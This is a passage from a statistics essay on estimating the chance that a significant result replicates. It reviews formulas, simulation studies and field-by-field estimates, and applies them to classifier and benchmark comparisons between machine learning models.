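A replication probability is the chance that the repeat's p-value falls below 0.05, while Cumming looked at the whole spread of p-values. In one simulation, two groups of 32 people had a true difference of half a standard deviation, giving a power of 52%. Over 25 runs of this experiment, the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.76, and 12 of the 25 were significant. The spread depends only on power. Groups of 8 with a true difference of one standard deviation, or groups of 800 with a tenth of one, would produce the same distribution, in which 36% of p-values are above 0.10.

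The spread is wider when only the first result is known. After an original with p = 0.05, Cumming calculates an 80% chance that the repeat's p-value falls between 0.00008 and 0.44. These figures are one-tailed, counting only results in the original direction. The two-sided equivalents are about twice as large, so the repeat could plausibly give anything from very strong evidence to almost none. This range of p-values is the same at any sample size. For models A and B, the 80% range for the repeat's lead runs from 0.2 to 4.2 points.

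Cumming also measured how well one p-value predicts the next. Using originals with p-values spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99 and 100 simulated repeats of each, the original p-value explained about 12% of the variance in the repeat p-values. With originals between 0.01 and 0.2, it explained under 5%. These figures slightly understate how informative p-values are, because the distance from 0.05 to 0.001 is tiny on the raw scale, even though the replication probability rises from 50% to 83% between them. But differences between p-values just below the threshold do tell us little about replication. A p-value of 0.03 gives a 56% chance of a significant repeat, only four percentage points more than 0.043.

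Cumming thinks confidence intervals do better because they show the uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval has an 83% chance of containing the next experiment's result. For A's lead, the interval runs from 0.1 to 4.3 points. The lead and its p-value together give the same information, but few people who saw the interval would expect the second experiment to find 2.2 again.

### A lower figure for the same case

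Llewelyn (2025), in *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication*, gives a replication probability of 0.283 for a result with p = 0.05, instead of 0.50. The two calculations start out identically, with a uniform prior and a predictive distribution whose standard deviation is √2 standard errors. They part ways over what counts as success. Under the usual formula the repeat must exceed 1.96 of its own standard errors. Llewelyn requires it to exceed 1.96 of the combined standard errors, which is 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77. The formula becomes:

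Φ(z/√2 − 1.96)

At z = 1.96 this gives Φ(−0.57) = 0.283, and for A's lead it gives 0.30. Llewelyn argues that the usual formula counts the repeat's variance a second time when it sets the significance threshold.

The usual formula does use the repeat's standard error twice, but for two separate purposes: to predict where the result will fall, and to decide whether that result is significant. The second use is the standard significance test, in which a researcher computing the repeat's p-value uses the repeat's own standard error and has no reason to add the uncertainty of an earlier experiment. A repeat that lands at 2.77 standard errors has a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. So 0.283 is the probability that the repeat reaches roughly p < 0.006, although Llewelyn presents it as the probability of reaching 0.05.

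Suppose someone repeats the comparison on a million new questions and finds that A leads B by 1 point. The standard error is now 0.03 points and the z-score is 29, which leaves no reasonable doubt that A is better. But the criterion uses the combined standard error, which is still 1.09 points because it includes the original's uncertainty. The repeat therefore needs a lead of 2.1 points to succeed, and it fails. Llewelyn accordingly reports that after p = 0.05 an almost infinitely large repeat succeeds only half the time. Yet under the uniform prior that the paper assumes, A is truly ahead with probability 0.975 after p = 0.05, and an infinitely large repeat would detect any true lead.

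Llewelyn's main argument for the formula is that it fits data. For clinical trials in the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews, other researchers had estimated replication rates of 0.29 after p = 0.05, 0.44 after p = 0.01 and 0.64 after p = 0.001. The formula gives 0.28, 0.45 and 0.64, while the usual formula gives 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated psychology experiments, 35 of 97 significant results (36%) were significant again. Llewelyn's formula predicts 34% from the original results' average p-value of 0.028.

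The close fit doesn't justify the derivation. The rates in medicine and psychology use the ordinary criterion, p < 0.05 in the repeat, while the formula computes the probability of a different event. The usual formula predicts higher rates than those observed because true effects in those fields tend to be smaller than the observed ones, contrary to the uniform prior. Using a stricter criterion also lowers the prediction, by a similar amount over part of the range. The match is weaker elsewhere. After p = 0.30, the Cochrane rate is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.11; after p = 0.50, the rate is 0.11 and the formula gives 0.07. In a field with a different mix of true effects, there is no reason to expect the stricter criterion to lower the prediction by the right amount. The observed rates are still useful because they suggest that 0.50 is too high for a p-value of 0.05 in at least some fields.

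### Why one experiment cannot settle the figure

In 2009 the psychologist Jeff Miller raised a more basic objection, that a single experiment gives too little information about the true effect to estimate the replication probability precisely. A result with p = 0.05 is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is compatible with true margins from 0 to 3.92 standard errors. A repeat succeeds with probability Φ(−1.96) = 0.025 at the bottom of this range and Φ(1.96) = 0.975 at the top. For A's lead, the probability ranges from 0.03 to 0.98.

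The range of replication probabilities is still wide at much smaller p-values. It runs from 0.13 to almost 1 at p = 0.005, and from 0.26 to almost 1 at p = 0.001. Most readers would consider a result with p = 0.001 settled, yet the true margin could be so small that about three out of four repeats would fail.

The objection also applies to the predictive estimate, which only averages over this uncertainty. At p = 0.05 with a uniform prior, θ − 1.96 follows the standard normal curve, so the power Φ(θ − 1.96) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate of 0.50 is therefore a reasonable probability for betting on one replication but a poor description of the true power, just as 0.50 is reasonable for betting on one toss of a coin whose bias is completely unknown but doesn't describe the coin's bias.

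After a result with p = 0.05, two repeats both succeed a third of the time, both fail a third of the time, and split the rest of the time. If they were independent tosses of a fair coin, both would succeed only a quarter of the time. Because the repeats share the same unknown true margin, one success raises the chance that the next succeeds from one half to two thirds. Cumming similarly warns that an 80% range for the next p-value applies to a single repeat, and that 100 repeats of the same experiment need not give about 80 p-values inside it.

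Miller distinguished this individual replication probability, which belongs to one experiment, from an aggregate one, which belongs to a whole field. The aggregate version is the share of significant results that would be significant again if researchers repeated all of them. Psicostat's *What is the Probability of Replicating a Statistically Significant Effect?* (2026), a set of course notes on Miller's article, gives the formula for a simple field in which a proportion π of the tested effects are real and every experiment on a real effect has the same power:

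aggregate probability = (π × power² + (1 − π) × 0.05²/2) / (π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05)

The denominator is the share of experiments that come out significant, and the numerator is the share that do so twice in the same direction. If half of the effects are real and the power is 80%, the result is 0.75. If a tenth are real and the power is 50%, it is 0.28. Miller points out that for most fields nobody knows the typical power or π, the share of effects that are real. The aggregate probability avoids the imprecision of a single experiment, but calculating it requires facts about all the others. Miller concluded that researchers generally cannot determine either the aggregate probability or the probability for an individual experiment.

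Miller's conclusion is too pessimistic if other results can supply the missing information, as the Cochrane trials do for medicine. Psicostat points to statistical models that combine the uncertainty in the observed effect with information about effect sizes across a field. But Miller is right about the limits of a single p-value, and a paper that reported "replication probability 0.52" would overstate its precision.

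### Using a rough estimate

Even a rough estimate can prevent bad plans. Suppose a team sees A's 2.2-point lead with p = 0.043 and decides to confirm it on another 1,000 questions. By this calculation, their chance of success is about even, which is lower than many would expect, even before allowing for true margins being smaller than observed ones. Senn considers this one of the two useful lessons of Goodman's result, as a warning to anyone planning a study similar to one that has just come out marginally significant.

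If the team's second run gives p = 0.30, that should be taken as only modest evidence that the first result was a fluke. A repeat would miss significance about 47% of the time if A's true margin were 2.2 points and 97.5% of the time if it were zero, so a miss is only about twice as likely in the second case.

Cumming shows how a series of such verdicts can mislead. Four simulated studies each measured the same six real, equally large effects with a power of 52%. Of the 24 results, 12 were significant, and the pattern looked meaningful. One effect had p = 0.004 in the first study and then 0.11, 0.20 and 0.11 in the others, like a discovery that had failed to replicate three times. Combining the four studies gave p = 0.0002 for that effect and 0.002 or less for all six. Someone comparing leaderboards or papers that disagree about which of two models is better could make the same mistake, and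 pooling the question-level results would be more informative than counting wins.

The estimates are also useful for comparing results. A result with p = 0.005 is much more likely to repeat than one with p = 0.043, and this order does not depend on the uniform prior as the probabilities do. The Cochrane rates are lower throughout, but they rise in the same order. To estimate the probabilities, a researcher needs some idea of how large true margins usually are and a formula that fits the test behind the p-value, since cross-validated comparisons don't produce the simple z-score assumed here.

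## Formulas for classifier comparisons and the simulations that tested them

The plug-in and predictive formulas assume that the z-score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of exactly 1, which is not true when two classifiers are compared over many datasets or by cross-validation on one. Berrar derived formulas for both designs and tested them on tens of thousands of simulated experiments.

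Berrar distinguishes three versions of the replication probability. The true version is the long-run chance that a repeat will be significant in the same direction, which nobody knows for a real experiment. The empirical version is the share of repeats that succeeded, so measuring it takes many repeats. The estimated version is a plug-in estimate from a single experiment, and its formula differs for each test. All three depend on the test, because a more powerful test gives significant results more often on the same data.

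### Counting wins across datasets

The simplest formula uses only the number of datasets on which each classifier wins. Suppose A beats B on 29 of 44 datasets. If the classifiers were equally good, this would be like 29 heads in 44 fair tosses, which has a p-value of 0.0488. It is also the smallest number of wins that reaches significance, so a repeat has to give at least 29 again. The formula takes A's chance of winning on a new dataset to be 29/44, or 0.66, and adds up the probabilities of every outcome from 29 to 44 wins:

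replication probability = P(29 or more wins in 44, if each has probability 0.66) = 0.57

The probability is above one half because wins are whole numbers, so a repeat can exactly match the original. About 13% of repeats would do so, and these count as successes.

The 95% confidence interval for A's chance of winning runs from 0.501 to 0.795. For these two values, the formula gives replication probabilities of 0.025 and 0.99, a range that Berrar considers too wide to be useful in practice. With a p-value of 0.0037, the lower replication probability is only 0.155. It exceeds 0.5 only when A wins on at least 35 of the 44 datasets (a p-value of about 0.0001).

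A second version starts from a uniform prior for A's chance of winning. After 29 wins, the average of the plausible values is (29 + 1)/(44 + 2), or 0.652, and the replication probability is 0.53, with a range from 0.04 to 0.98. Berrar calls this the Bayesian model, but it is a plug-in estimate because it puts one average value into the sum instead of averaging the result over all plausible values. The formula and full averaging agree for 29 wins, but for 35 wins the formula gives 0.98 and full averaging gives about 0.93.

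The same calculation works for a result that was not significant. If A wins on 24 of 44 datasets, the p-value is 0.65 and the chance that a repeat finds A significantly better is 0.09. But this estimate is imprecise, and the chance could be as high as 0.76.

### Using the size of the wins

Counting wins ignores how large they are, so Berrar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in practice. With enough datasets, its rank total converts to an approximate z-score, Z, and the formula becomes:

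replication probability = Φ((Z − 1.96)/s)

Here s is the standard deviation of Z across repeats. Setting s = 1 gives the ordinary plug-in estimate, but that value is right only when the classifiers are equally good, and Berrar sees no reason to expect it when they differ. One reason s can fall is that Z has a maximum, which is 3.9 with 20 datasets. Z reaches it when A wins on all of them, so it can vary little when A wins on nearly all.

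Berrar estimates s with the bootstrap. In each round, the researcher draws new training and test sets from each dataset's original ones, sampling cases with replacement, then trains and tests both classifiers on them. The results from all the datasets give one value of Z per round, and the standard deviation of Z over 300 rounds is the estimate of s. For 44 datasets this takes 26,400 training runs, which is feasible for small classifiers but not for large neural networks.

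The formula gives a replication probability of one half at the threshold of Z = 1.96, whatever the value of s. For stronger results, s does affect the probability, which at Z = 3 is 0.85 if s is 1 and 0.96 if s is 0.6.

The bootstrap redraws the cases within each dataset but keeps the same collection of datasets, so it suits a repeat on new data from the same sources. A repeat on different datasets can be much less likely to succeed. Suppose that A always beats B on 15 of 20 datasets and always loses on the other five, whatever the sample of cases. A repeat with new cases then always succeeds, with 15 wins and p = 0.041. If the repeat uses 20 new datasets and A has a 75% chance of winning on each, A wins on at least 15 only 62% of the time.

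### Ten-fold cross-validation

For cross-validation, Berrar starts from the t-statistic with Nadeau and Bengio's variance correction. With ten folds this statistic has nine degrees of freedom, and the significance threshold is 2.262 instead of 1.96. If the classifiers really differ, the formula assumes that the statistic follows a non-central t-distribution. This is like the ordinary t-distribution but shifted away from zero, with a longer tail on the far side. A number called the non-centrality parameter sets the size of the shift, and Berrar uses the observed t-statistic for it:

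replication probability = P(non-central t > 2.262, with 9 degrees of freedom and parameter t)

For t = 2.262 (p = 0.05), this gives 0.52, with a range from 0.05 to 0.998. The estimate reaches 0.95 at p = 0.0028, but the range is still 0.42 to 1.

### Four simulation studies

Checking these formulas requires many repeats of the same experiment on data from a known source, so Berrar generated synthetic data. Each of the four studies consisted of a series of groups of 1,000 experiments. Within a group, every experiment used the same setup but freshly sampled data. From one group to the next, Berrar changed one setting to make the difference between the classifiers more significant.

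The first two studies compared naive Bayes, which treats the features of each case as independent, with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. One used 20 datasets per experiment and the other 44. Both varied the size of the datasets, which in the first study started at 300 to 490 cases and grew by 50 with each group.

The other two studies used ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases. The third compared a support vector machine with a copy of itself that received the correct answers for 1% to 20% of the validation cases. The fourth compared a support vector machine with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and varied the number of features from 4 to 30.

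The formulas for multiple datasets did fairly well. In the third group of the first study, naive Bayes won on about 15 of the 20 datasets on average, which is just significant (p = 0.041). It won on at least 15 in 537 of the 1,000 experiments, an empirical replication probability of 0.54. The plain formula gives 0.62, and the version with a uniform prior gives 0.52. The Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in 778 of the same experiments. The Wilcoxon formula gives 0.73 with the bootstrapped standard deviation of 0.78 and 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1. Over all 21 groups, the bootstrap reduced the formula's average error from 0.073 to 0.010.

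The cross-validation formula was too optimistic for borderline results. When the copy of the support vector machine received 3% of the answers, the average t-statistic was 2.49 (p = 0.034). The formula predicted that 60% of experiments would be significant, but only 49.5% were. In the fourth study, with 11 features, the average t-statistic was 2.262, exactly the significance threshold, and the formula predicted 52%, but only 44.8% of experiments were significant.

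The error in the fourth study probably comes from using the group's average t-statistic as the non-centrality parameter. A non-central t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom has a long tail, which makes its average about 9% larger than its parameter. An average of 2.262 therefore corresponds to a parameter of about 2.07, for which the formula gives 0.45, almost exactly the observed figure.

This adjustment does not fully explain the third study. When the copy received 2% of the answers, the average t-statistic was 1.94 (p = 0.085) and 200 of the 1,000 experiments were significant. Berrar cites this case to show that a repeat can be significant when the original was not. But the formula would give about 0.41, twice the observed rate of 0.20. At 7%, it predicted 0.92, while the observed rate was 0.97. We would expect errors in these directions if the t-statistic varied less between repeats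 than the formula assumes.

That is likely here, because the variance correction accounts for overlap between training sets, which favours the same classifier in every fold. The copy's advantage came from randomly chosen answers, which are almost independent between folds, so the correction made the standard error about 1.45 times too large. The comparison is also unrealistic, because the copy can never do worse than the original on any fold.

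### Where the threshold of 0.003 comes from

For each study, Berrar reports the group whose empirical replication probability was closest to 0.95:

| Comparison | p-value | Estimated | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and support vector machine, 20 datasets | 0.0027 | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| Naive Bayes and support vector machine, 44 datasets | 0.0016 | 0.967 | 0.944 |
| Support vector machine and its assisted copy, cross-validation | 0.0043 | 0.920 | 0.966 |
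| Support vector machine and random forest, cross-validation | 0.0025 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Average | 0.0028 | 0.952 | 0.956 |

Berrar concludes that researchers who report new discoveries should aim for p-values of around 0.003, which is close to the threshold of 0.005 that other statisticians had proposed for such claims. Under the plain normal formula, the same replication probability requires a p-value of 0.0003, about ten times smaller.

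A replication probability of 0.95 requires a p-value of almost 0.003 in cross-validation but 0.0003 for a z-score, because the cross-validation t-test has only nine degrees of freedom. The t-statistic has to be about 4.1, which is 1.8 above its significance threshold, and the z-score has to be 3.6, which is 1.6 above its threshold. These distances are similar, but a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than the normal curve, so large values are more likely to occur by chance. If the same formula applied to a test with 99 degrees of freedom, the required p-value would be about 0.0004.

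For comparisons over several datasets, the difference comes from the bootstrapped standard deviation, s. The figures in the table imply that s was about 0.57 with 20 datasets and 0.65 with 44. If s is 0.6, a replication probability of 0.95 requires a Z of only 1.96 + 1.645 × 0.6 = 2.95, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. This looser threshold applies only if the repeat uses the same sources of data. With new datasets, s would usually be larger and the threshold stricter.

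The 0.003 figure therefore does not apply to a single benchmark with many questions. For models A and B, the standard deviation of the z-score across repeats is very close to 1. A lead of 3.2 points would have a p-value of 0.003, but its replication probability would be 0.84 by the plug-in formula and 0.76 by the predictive formula.

### What the simulations can confirm

Berrar calculated the estimated probabilities from the average result of the 1,000 experiments in each group. This average measures the true difference very precisely, but a researcher with one experiment does not have it. The simulations therefore confirm that the formulas give roughly the right power when the true difference is known, but they do not test how well the formulas predict a repeat from one observed p-value.

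*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) distinguishes actual power, which depends on the true effect, from post hoc power, its name for the plug-in estimate. The simulations checked the formulas against actual power, but a researcher who applies the formulas to a single result gets post hoc power.

Berrar acknowledges that the formulas assume a typical initial experiment, and gives an example of an atypical one. In one group of 1,000 experiments, naive Bayes won on about 15 of 20 datasets on average, but in 90 of the experiments it won on 18. A researcher who ran one of those 90 would get p = 0.0004. The plain formula would then give a replication probability of 0.99, when the actual probability was 0.54.

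Less extreme luck causes the same problem. An experiment in this group was significant only if naive Bayes won on at least 15 datasets, and for 15 wins the plain formula already gives a replication probability of 0.62. The formula therefore overestimated this probability for all 537 significant experiments. The errors would balance out only if researchers also applied the formula to nonsignificant results, which they have little reason to do.

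The finding that borderline p-values replicate about half the time also follows largely from the design. A group counts as borderline when its average statistic is at the threshold, and in any roughly symmetric distribution about half of the values lie above the average. In the simulations, skewed statistics and whole-number counts did not move the replication rate very far from one half.

Testing a forecast based on the p-value would mean collecting every experiment with a p-value near 0.05, whatever its true difference, and counting how many repeats succeed. The answer would depend on how common each true difference was, so the designer of a simulation could get almost any answer by choosing the mix. Suppose that A's true lead over B is 2.8 standard errors in half of all comparisons and zero in the rest. When A is ahead with p = 0.05, a repeat succeeds 67% of the time. If A has that true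 lead in only a tenth of comparisons, a repeat succeeds 29% of the time.

Vu and Faridani tested this kind of forecast on studies in experimental economics, psychology and social science. They used the original p-values and estimates of how large true effects are in each field to forecast whether a repeat would succeed. When they compared the forecasts with other researchers' replications, they could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The forecasts also had a lower average squared error than prediction markets, in which people bet on which studies will replicate. For a result with p = 0.05, the forecast probability that a repeat of the same size would succeed was between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the field. None of these fields is machine learning, but the results show how far a forecast that accounts for typical effect sizes can fall below the plug-in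 estimate.

Berrar also notes that the simulated repeats differed only in their random data. In practice, another researcher might choose datasets by different criteria, implement the methods slightly differently or retrain a neural network. This variation lowers the replication probability of any clearly significant result. Berrar sees no way to narrow the wide ranges with data from a single study but, unlike Jeff Miller, still recommends reporting the replication probability and its range alongside the p-value.

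### An earlier measure of replicability

Machine learning researchers had tried to measure replicability two decades earlier, but they looked only at repeats that split the same data differently. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, said that a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on how the data are split. An early definition counted an experiment as replicable only if ten different random splits of a dataset all gave the same test result. Bouckaert criticized this definition because it treats one disagreeing split the same as five, and because using more splits makes disagreement more likely.

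Bouckaert replaced it with the chance that two runs with different splits agree. If each run has a probability q of finding a significant difference, then:

replicability = q² + (1 − q)²

The probability that two runs of an experiment agree is never below one half, and it equals one half when the two possible outcomes are equally likely. A researcher can estimate it by repeating the experiment and calculating the proportion of pairs of runs that agree. Bouckaert proved that no other unbiased estimator that is a weighted sum of these agreements has a lower variance.

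Bouckaert compared naive Bayes with a decision-tree learner on synthetic data at four levels of true difference. At the level where agreement was lowest, two runs of ordinary ten-fold cross-validation with the Wilcoxon test agreed only 73% of the time. A t-test on Bouckaert's sorted averages from ten repetitions raised this to 91%. On some of 27 real datasets, the test result also changed depending on how the data were split.

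This measure differs from replication probability because it also counts two non-significant results as agreement. If two algorithms are equally good and the test has the correct 5% false-alarm rate, Bouckaert's replicability is 0.905, while the chance that a repeat is significant in the same direction is 0.025. The measure can also score a weaker test above a more powerful one. A test that detects a difference half the time scores 0.50, while one that detects it 20% of the time scores 0.68.

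Demšar ran into this problem in a 2006 comparison of statistical tests for classifiers. Each experiment compared two algorithms on ten datasets drawn at random from 40 real ones, and Demšar repeated the draw 1,000 times. The datasets changed between these repeats, whereas Bouckaert's and Berrar's repeats kept them fixed. The Wilcoxon test appeared the least reliable by Bouckaert's measure, because its greater power kept its p-values closer to 0.05, but the most reliable when Demšar measured replicability by how much the p-values varied. For marginally significant differences, Demšar recommended comparing the algorithms on as many suitable datasets as possible.

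## Allowing for true margins that are smaller than observed ones

A result with p = 0.05 has an even chance of replicating only if, before the experiment, very large true margins were as plausible as small ones. In most fields large effects are much rarer than small ones, which lowers the replication probability of a borderline result, often to a third or less. Researchers have estimated how large true effects usually are in medicine, economics and psychology, but apparently not in machine learning.

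### Small margins with good luck

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 comparisons like the one between models A and B, each on 1,000 questions with a standard error of 1.09 points. The true lead is 0.5 points in 800 of them and 3 points in the other 200. We want to know which comparisons produce an observed lead close to 2.2 points, say between 2.0 and 2.4.

About 11% of the comparisons with a 3-point true lead produce an observed lead near 2.2 points, which makes 22. Only about 4% of those with a half-point true lead do, but there are four times as many of them, which makes 35. So about three in five of the observed leads near 2.2 points come from pairs of models that are almost equally good. A repeat is significant 7% of the time for these pairs and 79% of the time for pairs with a 3-point true lead, so about 20 of the 57 leads would replicate, or 35%.

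Over all 1,000 comparisons, the observed leads match the true leads on average. But among the 57 comparisons with an observed lead of about 2.2 points, the true lead averages only 1.5 points, because chance raised more of their observed leads than it lowered.

The predictive estimate of 0.52 for A's lead starts from a uniform prior, which does not account for this. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022) argue in *How large should the next study be?* that a very wide prior, though often chosen to express ignorance, implies that the true effect is probably many standard errors from zero. If that were so, nearly every experiment would give a highly significant result.

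### The shrinkage formula

A simple way to allow for the usual size of true margins is to assume that, across the comparisons in a field, they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ measured in standard errors of the experiment. Centring it on zero is reasonable when the choice of which model to call A is arbitrary.

An observed z-score is the true margin θ plus luck. The true margins have a variance of τ² and the luck has a variance of 1, so observed z-scores have a variance of 1 + τ². The share of this that comes from true margins is:

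s = τ²/(1 + τ²)

This share, s, is also the shrinkage factor. If we observe a z-score of z, our best estimate of θ is s × z. With τ = 1, half of the variation between z-scores is luck, so our best estimate of the true margin is half the observed one.

The estimate is still uncertain. Knowing z removes a fraction s of the variance of θ, which leaves τ² × (1 − s), and this simplifies to s. The repeat's z-score is θ plus new luck, so its mean is s × z and its variance is s + 1. The chance that it exceeds 1.96 is:

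replication probability = Φ((s·z − 1.96)/√(1 + s))

When τ is very large, s is close to 1 and the replication probability is close to the predictive estimate. For A's lead, with z = 2.03, the replication probability is 0.22 if τ = 1, 0.40 if τ = 2 and 0.46 if τ = 3. The corresponding estimates of the true lead are 1.1, 1.8 and 2.0 points.

| p-value | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
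| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.043 (A over B) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Whatever the value of τ, a result with p = 0.05 has at most a 50% chance of replicating. If τ is 1, even a result with p = 0.001 is more likely to fail than to replicate, because true margins large enough for reliable replication are very rare in such a field.

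### Estimates from medical trials

To use the formula we need to know τ, or better, the whole distribution of true effects. We can't observe true effects, but we can estimate their distribution from a large collection of z-scores. Van Zwet and Goodman did this with 45,955 results from the Cochrane Database, one from each study.

They fitted the z-scores with a mixture of four normal curves. Each z-score is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random error with a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve (deconvolution) gives the distribution of true effects. By this estimate, the median study had only a 15% chance of a significant result in the right direction (its power), although trial designers usually aim for 80% or 90%. Only 12% of the studies had a power of at least 80%. As a check, the average power implied by the distribution was 29%, close to the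 30% of results in the database that were significant.

This distribution gives the Cochrane rates that Llewelyn's formula happened to match, such as 0.29 for p = 0.05. It also gives 0.34 for p = 0.03 and 0.50 for p = 0.005. A medical result therefore needs a p-value of about 0.005 to have the even chance of replicating that the simplest calculation gives at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Nobody repeated these trials, so the accuracy of the rates depends on the model, which assumes that the z-scores contain only true effects and random error. Van Zwet and Goodman acknowledge that the database may still reflect some publication bias and selective analysis. Either would make the z-scores too large, so the true rates could be even lower.

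A result with a low replication probability can still point the right way. Under the same distribution, an effect with p = 0.05 has the right sign 93% of the time, and a repeat gives the same sign 83% of the time. Most failed repeats show a smaller effect in the same direction.

Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used the same method on 23,551 randomized trials. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, they estimated that 37% would replicate, and that half of the trials overstated the true effect by at least 56%. They also published the four components of their distribution, so we can work out what it would imply for A's lead if benchmark comparisons resembled medical trials:

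| Share of all trials | τ | Share of trials with z = 2.03 | Replication probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.61 | 24% | 0.11 |
| 31% | 1.42 | 36% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 2.16 | 35% | 0.41 |
| 7% | 5.64 | 5% | 0.50 |

The third column adjusts the shares for how often each group produces a z-score of 2.03. Averaging the last column with these adjusted shares as weights gives 0.31, and the estimated true lead is 1.4 points.

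A single normal distribution can't reproduce this mixture exactly. The true effects in all four groups together have a standard deviation of 2.1, and putting τ = 2.1 into the formula gives 0.41 instead of 0.31. This is because the small group of trials with very large effects accounts for half of the variance but contributes few borderline results. A τ of about 1.4 gives 0.31 for A's lead. The mixture also shrinks weak results more than strong ones, keeping 64% of the observed effect at z = 2.03 and 85% at z = 5, whereas a single normal distribution shrinks every result by the same proportion.

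In an earlier paper on these trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) found that a just-significant estimate typically overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. They proposed shrinking the results of individual trials using the distribution from the whole database. They expected objections to treating a new trial as a random draw from thousands of others, because a researcher usually knows something about the particular treatment, but answered that the shrunken result is still a useful reference point. A researcher with good reasons for optimism can treat the database's probability of success as a lower bound, and one with reasons for pessimism can treat it as an upper bound.

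### Estimates from economics, psychology and social science

Vu and Faridani estimated the distribution of true effects in three sets of published experiments that other teams had systematically repeated: 18 laboratory experiments in economics, 73 findings in psychology and 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Journals prefer significant results, so the published z-scores are a biased sample, and the method estimates the chance of publication together with the distribution of true effects. It assumes that true effects and standard errors are unrelated and that each follows a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for positive numbers. The replication probability is again the average power over the plausible true effects.

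The table compares these estimates with those for medicine. The last column is the value of τ at which the shrinkage formula gives the same probability for p = 0.05.

| Field | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p-value needed for 0.8 | Matching τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science experiments | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.00005 | 1.0 |
| Economics, laboratory experiments | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.00006 | 1.15 |
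| Medicine (Cochrane) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 | about 0.0001 | 1.3 |

In experimental economics, a result at the 0.05 threshold fails to replicate three times out of four. Only 3 of the 18 economics experiments had a p-value small enough for a replication probability of 0.8. Lowering the p-value from 0.10 to 0.05, which many researchers treat as the step from suggestive to significant, raises the replication probability by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

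Replication probabilities vary widely around these averages. Vu and Faridani estimate that 77% of social science findings with p = 0.05 have a replication probability below 5%, so a small minority accounts for most of the successful replications. They estimate that the share below 5% is 30% in psychology and 20% in economics.

The matching τ is accurate only near p = 0.05. At p = 0.005 in economics, the shrinkage formula with τ = 1.15 gives a replication probability of 0.39, but Vu and Faridani's estimate is 0.46. As in medicine, very large effects are more common than under a normal distribution, so strong results replicate more often than the formula predicts.

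With so few findings per field, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Vu and Faridani developed a second method that assumes no shape but needs far more data. They applied it to 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles in leading economics journals. For randomized trials, the replication probability at p = 0.05 was 0.34. For three observational designs, it was between 0.43 and 0.50, close to the figure from a uniform prior. The events behind an observational study can't be rerun, so replication here means drawing a hypothetical new sample from the same population, and these higher figures have not been tested against real replications.

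Sample size explains most of the differences between fields. Vu and Faridani plotted the replication probability at p = 0.05 against the median sample size for the seven groups of studies, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A larger sample has a smaller standard error, so the same true effect is more standard errors from zero. Seven points are few, and the fields differ in other ways, but the shrinkage formula predicts this relationship.

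The earlier finding that sample size cancels out of the replication probability holds only if the observed margin is our best estimate of the true one. If we know how large true effects usually are, a borderline result from a small study needs an implausibly large true effect or a lot of luck, and luck is usually the better explanation.

### Checking the forecasts against real replications

Vu and Faridani compared their forecasts with real replications of 70 findings. They used the replications' actual sample sizes, which were usually larger than those of the original studies. Using these sizes raised the expected replication rate in economics from 0.49 to 0.57. The rival forecasts were the final prices of prediction market contracts, traded by researchers, that paid out if a finding replicated.

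They first checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, findings with a 30% forecast replicated about 30% of the time. The model's forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated (p = 0.76 for a departure from perfect calibration), whereas the markets were too optimistic (p = 0.08). They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220.

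A difference of 0.004 on 70 findings is negligible, and the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217). Still, the model used only published test statistics and did as well as researchers who could read the papers, which is impressive. Both scores are only modestly better than 0.25, so forecasting individual replications remains hard. The test also covered repeats of various sizes after originals with many different p-values, so the figure of 0.10 to 0.25 for a same-size repeat at p = 0.05 is an extrapolation from a model that passed this broader test.

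Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled prediction market data from four replication projects, covering 103 findings. The average market price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. If a price of at least 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 75 of the 103 findings (73%). Their predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success, since only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated.

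The original p-value also helped predict replication. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time (34 of 46), and the rest replicated 28% of the time (16 of 57). Predicting success only when the p-value was at most 0.005 would therefore have been right for 75 of the 103 findings, as often as the markets were. Most of the repeats used larger samples than the originals, so repeats of the same size would probably have succeeded less often in both groups.

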